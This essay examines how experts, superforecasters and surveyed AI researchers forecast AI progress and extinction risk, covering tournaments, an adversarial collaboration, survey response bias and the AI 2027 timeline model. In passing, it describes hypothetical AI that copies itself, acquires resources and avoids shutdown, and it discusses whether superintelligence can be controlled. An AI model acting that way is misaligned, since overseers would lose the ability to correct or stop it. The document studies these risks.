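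All this fits the charge that the field selects its own members, but effective altruism cannot easily explain the whole gap. The median expert put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55 per cent, more than seven times the median superforecaster's 0.074 per cent. Yet effective altruists usually rate nuclear war well below AI as a threat to human survival. Toby Ord, a philosopher in the movement, put the existential risk from nuclear war at a hundredth of the risk from AI. If the movement's opinions were driving the experts' estimates, the experts should have been less worried about nuclear war than they were. Perhaps people who spend their careers on a danger rate it higher than others do, either because they know more about it or because they chose the career already thinking the danger was large.

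Question wording may matter more than any of this. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds (such as "1 in 10,000") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, because most had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities. Even a thousandth of that effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

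### Which group predicted AI progress better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about what AI systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
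| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These figures are best read as the probability of progress at least as fast as what occurred. A calibrated forecaster is surprised by fast progress about as often as by slow progress, so over many questions her figures should average about 50 per cent. Both groups averaged well below that, and the more sceptical group averaged lower. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters only about once in 1,000 attempts. But they are not independent, because a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could produce all four errors.

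The superforecasters' caution served them better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, so their scepticism about AI looks like part of a general expectation that technology moves slowly. That expectation helped their forecasts for hydrogen but seriously hurt their forecasts for language models.

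These strengths and weaknesses roughly cancelled out over all the resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse than either. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula.

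Concern about extinction did not predict accuracy in either direction. When the institute compared each person's short-run score with their estimates of long-run risks, all the correlations were close to zero. This is evidence against the idea that either worried or sceptical forecasters are simply bad at forecasting, but it is weak. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of anyone's skill, noise pushes correlations towards zero, and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI.

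Whether forecasters with good records seem worried about AI depends on which forecasters are chosen. One commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, and the forecasting website Metaculus had both done well in recent contests and gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that they might have noticed the pattern because their own estimates were higher. A sceptic could as easily cite the superforecasters, who have good records and low estimates.

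### The expert panel and a sceptic's bets

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May of that year. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such a system arrives this century, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In 2022 the superforecasters had given later dates than the experts, although the people and the question were different.

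Another of the institute's 2026 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The median expert made the same error in 2022 and apparently has not revised their forecasts enough since. Underestimating progress seems to be common among experts in general, so it is not evidence of anything peculiar to sceptics about catastrophe. But it counts against a common version of the bias charge, that people close to AI expect too much from it.

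Few of the forecasters most open to that charge sit on such panels. The institute's chief executive has written that surprisingly few of the experts it surveys in industry and policy predict the transformative change that AI companies' leaders talk about, which makes it hard to compare the two groups' records fairly. The median expert could be expecting change too late, and the most excited forecasters much too early.

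The economist Bryan Caplan, who does not expect AI to end the world, also has a forecasting record, and it is unusually easy to check because he makes public bets on fixed terms. In January 2023, after ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his midterm exams, he bet Matthew Barnett at even odds that no AI would be able to get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm that March. One exam does not decide the bet, but AI still had almost six years to pass the others. Caplan, like the superforecasters, had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

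Barnett went on to co-found Mechanize, whose founders wrote the attack on "unfalsifiable" doom stories. He expected AI to improve quickly but still rejects the usual arguments for expecting catastrophe. A forecaster can therefore have a good record on AI capabilities and be sceptical about extinction, and could also have a bad record and be worried.

Caplan also has a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the end of the world. Yudkowsky could not collect winnings after extinction, so Caplan paid him $100 in advance in 2017. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world's survival until then would be only weak evidence about who reasoned better. Caplan's bets are also a small sample from one sceptic, who chose which ones to make.

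### Twenty-two people who disagreed about extinction

Accuracy on benchmarks may not reveal who is right about extinction, so the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether forecasters could agree on something that would. It used an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together, agreeing beforehand what each result would show. The institute's summary describes 22 participants chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. Everyone in the worried group was an expert in a relevant field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. As in the tournament, comparing the worried with the sceptics therefore also meant comparing specialists with generalists.

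The participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says that people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and largely understood each other's arguments by the end. The worried group's median moved from about 25 per cent to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' median from about 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent.

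The worried group's forecast fell by five percentage points, 250 times as much as the sceptics' rise of 0.02 points. The changes in odds were much closer in size, with the worried group's odds falling by a quarter and the sceptics' rising by a fifth. The two groups' odds started about 330 times apart and ended about 210 times apart. Both moves are small enough that one or two people changing their minds could have caused them.

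The main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute, and these had to resolve by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute scored each one by its value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her view. The institute's data repository, *adversarial collab*, gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of doom from AI at 3 per cent. She sees a 15 per cent chance that a cybersecurity breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Because she would say 3 per cent whether or not this happened, the question has no value as a crux for her.

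The crux that would most change the worried group's estimate was whether a body such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would also raise the sceptics' estimate, from about 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent, but they gave it only about a 1 per cent chance. Since a consistent forecaster's possible future estimates must average out to her present one, a negative answer would lower the sceptics' estimate only to about 0.09 per cent. On average, they should expect their estimate to change by less than 0.02 percentage points in either direction.

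Even the best short-term crux would, in expectation, close only about one point of the roughly 25-point gap. The title of the later journal version reflects this disappointment: *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the study as an exploration of "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

The participants' other answers help to explain why the cruxes accounted for so little of the disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95 per cent of economically relevant areas, and the worried group gave 88 per cent. If we treat such AI as a precondition for catastrophe, we can divide each group's median probability of catastrophe by its median probability of such AI. This puts the chance of catastrophe given such AI at about 23 per cent for the worried group and 0.13 per cent for the sceptics. This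 rough calculation suggests that the groups disagree almost entirely about what happens after powerful AI arrives. A sceptic who became certain that such AI would arrive by 2100 would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12 to 0.13 per cent.

Benchmark results mostly bear on when powerful AI will arrive, so a forecaster's record on them is weak evidence of how reliable she is on extinction. The record has some relevance, because an earlier arrival leaves more years for something to go wrong before 2100. It also gives society less time to adapt, which should worry a sceptic who expects it to adapt in time. But a sceptic could have underestimated progress on every benchmark since 2022 and still be right that people will keep control of the systems.

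The groups also disagreed less about the distant future. The institute asked about the next thousand years and widened the question to include AI causing the deaths of half of humanity along with a large fall in well-being. The worried group put the probability at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. The groups also estimated when AI would displace humans from control of events, which could include people choosing to defer to AI advisers. The median year was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Many of the sceptics apparently accept that AI could eventually do enormous harm but expect it to take centuries longer, which makes it hard to attribute their low estimates for 2100 to an inability to face the thought of catastrophe.

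The lack of convergence could have arisen without bias. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two honest Bayesians who start from the same prior, and whose current estimates are common knowledge between them, must hold the same estimate. The 22 participants knew one another's views and remained far apart, so they did not meet all of Aumann's conditions, but we cannot tell from the theorem which condition failed. Stubborn people would have behaved this way, and so would honest people who started from different priors about how resilient civilization is. Honest people would also have hardly moved if they had heard the other side's best arguments before the project began.

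The cruxes could settle this, though more hours of discussion would not. Each participant stated in advance how far a given answer would move their forecast, so their later behaviour can be judged against those statements. If METR reported that AI models could replicate themselves and evade deactivation, and the sceptics stayed at 0.1 per cent, saying the finding was less important than they had thought, that would be strong evidence of motivated reasoning. So would a worried forecaster's refusal to lower their estimate if 2030 passed without such a report. A participant might have a good reason to depart from the earlier statement, such as an unforeseen flaw in METR's test, but a pattern of departures that protected the original views would be hard to excuse.

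### What the two sides disagree about when they talk

The collaboration's participants were few and unusual. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the source of the disagreement in a much larger set of conversations. For *Why They Disagree*, they collected transcripts of 463 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests often discuss technology for two or three hours, and used language models to break the arguments about AI into their parts.

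GPT-4.1 divided each transcript into single-topic passages. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then worked on the same passages separately, and GPT-4.1 compared and combined their results. The models reduced each argument to a conclusion and a list of premises, and sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They also added any unstated premises the argument needed. All three models agreed at least 75 per cent of the time on every task, which shows that the method is fairly consistent but not that it is correct.

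Of 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, 82 concerned extinction. The models classed 43 of these as pessimistic, 26 as optimistic and 13 as neutral. Truong and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and had the models find the root of each disagreement, meaning the earliest conflict that did not depend on another. They found genuine disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun held that designers can control how AI behaves, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy held that controlling a superintelligence is fundamentally impossible.

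Causal claims, forecasts and definitions were the root of a disagreement more often than their frequency in the arguments would predict. In a revised version from September 2026, which extends the podcast sample to episode 493, causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements over extinction, and values account for 11.1 per cent. Truong and colleagues interpret the underlying dispute as being about whether advanced AI will behave as its designers intend or develop properties they cannot anticipate.

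The method may have made values look less important than they are. Speakers left more than 90 per cent of their moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. The models are likely to give both sides the same obvious premise, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad, in which case the comparison would show no moral disagreement. Truong and colleagues also cite earlier work by Koçak in which language models identified the sources of conflict nearly as well as people but attributed too many of them to causal beliefs. The number of pairs also overstates the amount of evidence, because all 1,118 came from 69 conclusions, each of which appeared dozens of times.

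Even so, people who disagree about extinction plausibly disagree mostly about what will happen. Values matter more to questions about what to do, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress. The finding is also a problem for critics who treat worry about AI as a creed, because experiments can support or undermine the claim that designers cannot anticipate what advanced systems will do.

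The analysis by Truong and colleagues does not show that either side reached its view honestly. It assumes only that speakers were trying to be coherent, not that they were sincere, and someone who wanted AI to be safe or dangerous for other reasons would also argue about causes. The speakers' occupations give a weak clue about one such motive, advertising. If warnings were mainly advertising, executives should have sounded more pessimistic than academics. Across all the AI topics they sounded less pessimistic, although the difference was only marginally significant, and they may be just as sincere as the academics.

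## Surveys of AI researchers and who answers them

The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies had agreed to think hard about catastrophe, which most AI researchers never do. Evidence about what ordinary researchers believe comes largely from AI Impacts, a small research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed people who publish at major AI conferences. In its best-known result, the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. If worried researchers were much more likely than others to fill in the questionnaire, that figure could be a selection effect.

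### The extinction questions

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 edition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They offered $50, sent many reminders and got answers from 2,778 people, or 15 per cent.

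Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, which kept the questionnaire to about 15 minutes. Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone was also asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

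| Outcome in question | Median answer | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 38% |

A commenter on the AI Impacts summary of the results asked whether the first two medians were nonsensical. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The medians differ so much mainly because people like round numbers. Few choose anything between 5 and 10 per cent, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once half the respondents say 10 or more, and a difference of four percentage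 points in that share was enough to double it.

The same caution applies to the newest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organizers invited 19,874 people, about 10 per cent responded, and 1,580 remained after those invited by mistake were removed. On the general extinction question, the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. The comparable figure for 2023, weighted by the number who answered each version, is about 47 per cent. The doubled median therefore reflects a rise of four or five percentage points in the share of answers at or above 10 per cent, which is small enough that a change in who responded could account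 for it.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

Respondents to the 2023 survey also forecast when machines would surpass people at everything. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. These dates seem inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. In the newest edition, the dates were 2042 and 2098.

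Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. People in the occupations group had already estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of one of the last jobs to be automated. This may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

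The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year by which the chance of an event would reach a stated level, and half gave the chance that it would happen by a stated year. For high-level machine intelligence, the forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance after 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second.

A writer worried about AI can quote 2047 and a sceptic can quote 2116, and both will be citing the survey accurately. The organizers did not pick one date over the other, since their abstract gives both. The gap between the dates suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind.

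### The complaint about the organizers

After the 2023 results appeared, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that several researchers thought the survey leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers suspected that the effective altruist movement had influenced the questions.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questionnaire and declined to take part. He said that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics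 researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She objected that the organizers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and guessed that junior people were more likely to reply.

Grace told the magazine that if the criticism was that the organizers were effective altruists, it was "probably hard to head off". She pointed out that she had written a well-developed case against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and said that views within AI Impacts varied more than people thought. In the *FAQ* she wrote for AI Impacts in 2025, she added that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. Most of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents, and she thought it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to reintroduce it.

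The organizers' funding and opinions could have affected the result only through the questions or who answered them. Readers can examine both without knowing what anyone at AI Impacts believes. Dietterich refused to answer because of his views on the questions, which is a small example of selection.

Randomly varying the wording partly tests whether it influenced the answers. The share of worried answers differed by at most ten points across the three versions of the extinction question, but all three mentioned extinction. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can see a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation. But they support Dietterich's complaint that the first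 survey does not emphasise what researchers would choose to emphasise.

The organizers did not ask for odds instead of percentages, a change that drastically lowered the public's estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Grace argues that someone with a tiny number in mind would round it to 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. This is reasonable, although a commenter on her summary suspected that many people write 5 per cent to mean "small chance, don't know".

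### Checks on who answered

The vague invitation made it harder for people to decide whether to respond based on their opinions about risk. The opening page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) is similarly neutral, describing a study of "progress in artificial intelligence". About 15 per cent of those who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished the survey, compared with only 73 per cent of the 738 respondents in 2022.

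Some invitees might have recognized the organizers. While trying to raise the response rate in 2022, Grace sent some invitations with no logo and others with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent group of researchers worried about AI. Response rates were about the same, although she says this was not a careful experiment.

The organizers also looked up the traits of people who had not responded to the 2023 survey. Women responded at about 66 per cent of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84 per cent of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the survey's estimates of that risk. Seniority made little difference to the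 probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes, so Mitchell's guess about junior researchers, even if correct, would not change the result much. However, two researchers of the same sex, seniority and background can hold opposite opinions about AI risk, and this test does not show whether those opinions affected who answered.

Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough upper limit on the number of committed AI safety researchers. Even if all of them gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, removing them would lower the share of respondents giving that answer to the general question only from 47 to about 41 per cent. Among people who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents. Grace and colleagues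 also found that 55 per cent of those they asked attributed people's concerns about AI risk largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, which would be unlikely if the sample were full of campaigners.

This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result. It also means that much of the result comes from people who had barely considered the question, so their answers are better evidence of their first impressions than of the danger.

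Another standard check in survey research is to compare people who answer at once with those who answer only after several reminders, because the late respondents may resemble people who never answer. The AI Impacts FAQ reports no such comparison, though it should be easy to make. In the 2022 trials, 8 or 9 per cent responded at first, and reminders typically raise the rate to about 17 per cent, so roughly half the respondents needed prompting. If these late respondents were clearly less worried than the others, the published figures would probably be too high.

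### How different the silent 85 per cent would have to be

When only 15 per cent of the researchers invited to a survey respond, the share of all those invited who hold a given view could fall within a wide range. Suppose that 40 per cent of respondents are worried, meaning that they give extinction at least a 10 per cent chance. The share of everyone invited who is worried would then be 6 per cent if none of the non-respondents were worried, and 91 per cent if all of them were. One critic, who posts as lilly, noted that leading medical journals usually refuse to publish surveys with response rates below 60 per cent.

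These extremes are very unlikely, so it is more useful to ask how much response rates would have to differ for the true share of worried researchers to be 20 per cent rather than 40. Worried respondents make up 6 per cent of all researchers surveyed (40 per cent of the 15 per cent who answered). The other 14 per cent would have to come from the 85 per cent who did not answer, so about 16.5 per cent of non-respondents would be worried. The response rate would then be 30 per cent among worried researchers (6 out of 20) and about 11 per cent among the rest (9 out of 80), so worried researchers would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to respond.

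Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar estimate in the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). He thought even a twofold difference in response rates would be surprising, because the invitation was so vague and the largest differences between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the others, the true share of worried researchers would be about 31 per cent. If the others were 1.5 times as likely to respond, it would be 50 per cent.

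The famous median of 5 per cent is more sensitive to who responds. On the question that everyone received, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only half of all researchers, and any larger difference in response rates would put the median for all researchers below 5 per cent. A difference of that size would not be surprising. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of similar researchers by another team, in which the median was 2 per cent.

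The surveys are therefore better evidence that many AI researchers see a serious risk than they are for any particular median. Their results are also close on whether AI safety should have higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68 per cent of machine-learning researchers thought it should, and the AI Impacts figures for 2023 and 2024 were 70 and 72 per cent.

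Lilly suggested inviting a smaller random sample and paying each person $100. Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Her later FAQ still lists much higher payments as a way to measure the remaining bias.

### Familiarity and concern

AI Impacts found that people who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities of disaster than those who hadn't. Severin Field examined this relationship more closely in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he was affiliated with.

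Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to share intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three per cent of participants had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with the safety ideas, while the most concerned were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning ideas.

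Field concludes that better communication about AI safety should start with its basic concepts, on the view that sceptical researchers are dismissing arguments they have never encountered. But the causation could run the other way, with people who already find the danger plausible reading about it and learning the vocabulary, much of which worried writers invented. Similarly, someone who can explain what a rising sign is probably believes in astrology more than someone who can't, but ignorance is not why most people reject astrology. A sceptic could add that the most worried participants knew less about how present systems work. A worried researcher could reply that the difference was slight, and that knowing about Markov random fields, one of the concepts on Field's list, does little to qualify anyone to predict what a superintelligent system would do.

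The sample makes the link between familiarity and concern even harder to interpret. About ten participants were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their jobs. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for the academics. Ten people this different from the rest could produce a good part of the correlation. The correlation among the academics alone would be more informative.

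An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the arguments to researchers chosen at random and seeing whether they became more worried. Field's survey included a small experiment of this kind, in which each participant read one of four brief passages and rated the same statements before and after. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. With fewer than 30 people per passage, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, and reading a brief passage is a poor substitute for knowing a field. None of the passages argued against worrying, so the experiment did not test whether worried researchers would change their minds after reading the best sceptical arguments.

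## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Many of the researchers who answered those surveys seem to have had no settled forecast. The AI Futures Project had one, and it published the AI 2027 scenario along with the model behind the scenario's timing and the computer code. Several people then searched the model and code for the choices that made the date early.

### The scenario and its timeline model

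AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over more of its own research. In March 2027, OpenBrain develops a "superhuman coder". With 5 per cent of its computing budget, the company could run thirty copies of this system for every human research engineer it employs. Each copy would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. AI research then accelerates, and superintelligence follows within the year.

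Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a real company would develop a superhuman coder. Their simpler model extends a trend that METR had measured in AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. The model starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate and assumes that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

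The shape of the curve makes a large difference. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, 45 per cent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and 10 per cent to growth that slows down. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each takes a little over 16 doublings. These take about 73 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months, but only about 37 if the first takes 4.5 months and each one after it is 10 per cent quicker than the last. The model then adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap enough, subtracts about a month because companies have better systems than they release, and speeds up the process to allow for AI's help with AI research.

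A more elaborate model, called "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It estimates when AI will match the best human experts on those tasks, then adds time for the gaps between a test and real work, such as coping with huge codebases or working without automatic feedback. Three professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch also supplied estimates. These were the median dates for a superhuman coder in April 2025:

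| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 | 2027 | None |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement, including factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

FutureSearch endorsed the method in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, but its forecasters thought the gaps would take longer to cross. Leaving aside the time horizon itself, Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to about 25 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and FutureSearch's to about 62. Most of those estimates were judgements, because no system had crossed the gaps and there was little data on how long it would take. Someone who accepts the model's structure can therefore still change its forecast by several years by choosing different estimates for the gaps.

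### What titotal found

In June 2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the model. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* goes through the objections in turn.

Titotal pointed out that the superexponential curve reaches an infinite time horizon on the same date whatever time horizon it starts from. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months. If AI's time horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would need another 36 doublings to reach ten working years but would get there only about eight months later, whereas exponential growth would take an extra 13 years.

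The team replied that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable rather than simply with time. This is a fair answer to the thought experiment, but it doesn't justify the 10 per cent figure. The team admits that it spent little time considering other curves before publishing, and agrees with titotal that many curves fit the past data and lead to very different dates.

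Another objection exposed a bug in the model. When Titotal ran it backwards, it reproduced the past poorly. The team had meant AI to speed up research 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold by the time a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, the speed-up should have been 1.87-fold, but the code made it 3.06-fold. Fixing this mistake alone made the median forecast date nine months later.

The team also made corrections that another reader, Peter Johnson, had suggested, and a few small ones of its own. With Lifland's estimates, all the changes moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

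Some of titotal's complaints were about presentation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had adjusted by judgement. The team agreed that its write-up had not made this fully clear, and it has since dropped RE-Bench from its modelling. A widely shared graph of the time horizons expected in AI 2027 showed a simplified curve rather than the model's output, and the team later found another bug in that curve.

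### Mistakes and motives

The corrections moved the date more than two years later, as would be expected if the forecast were biased toward early dates. But titotal was criticizing an early date, and people who think a date is too early are more likely to find the mistakes that made it early. The bug in the graph instead made AI 2027 seem to predict faster progress during 2025 than the model did, so new results that only matched the graph were ahead of the model. Lifland also published an overall median of 2030, later than either of his models gave, because he suspected they were missing something. A forecaster bending the models to get an early date would have had little reason to do that.

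The superexponential curve is harder to judge. The team concedes that its original reasoning was underdeveloped and one of its arguments flawed, but it now thinks it should have given the curve a probability above 45 per cent. It offers two better arguments. The first is that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling cannot reach. The second is that long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to another, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how soon the doublings should start to speed up.

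When forecasters keep a conclusion after abandoning their first reasons for it, they may be engaging in motivated reasoning, or they may have had a sound intuition that they couldn't yet defend. When Lifland returned to the question, he guarded against bias by estimating how much easier some doublings are than others before seeing what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling between hours and weeks takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, and each doubling between weeks and years about 30 per cent less. The team chose a median of 8 per cent for its next model, slightly more cautious than the original 10.

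The team was less careful in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) dates the automation of coding in three ways, by extrapolating time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, was struck that all three gave him basically the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs to all three and already had a date in mind, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if a different person had chosen the inputs to each. In a note, the team concedes that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, except for Lifland, who saw the results of a simplified model first.

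Titotal declined to offer a competing model, saying it would probably also be very shaky. That is reasonable, but it leaves others no alternative model to check. Publishing a model's code makes its questionable choices easier to find, so we should expect critics to find more of them in forecasts that come with code than in those that don't, whichever side the forecasts favour. To show that a choice was motivated, a critic would also need evidence that the forecaster would have chosen differently if the result had come out the other way.

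### Who grades the predictions

The team has graded the scenario's dated predictions itself. It first estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In its August 2026 update, it raised this estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

Between the two gradings, the team removed its predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and began to grade AI's effect on software research separately for public and internal systems. The rise from 65 per cent might partly reflect these changes rather than faster progress, though there may be good reasons to drop old predictions.

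The scenario's biggest error concerned public attention to AI. The survey the team had chosen to measure it showed no increase. AI seemed much more prominent to the team than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. A reader objected that this impression came from the sort of people who react to every new development in AI. A team member agreed that, other things being equal, people should trust the survey more than the team's impressions. The update also reports that the scenario's account of mid-2026 seemed wrong, because China did not appear to have consolidated its AI projects.

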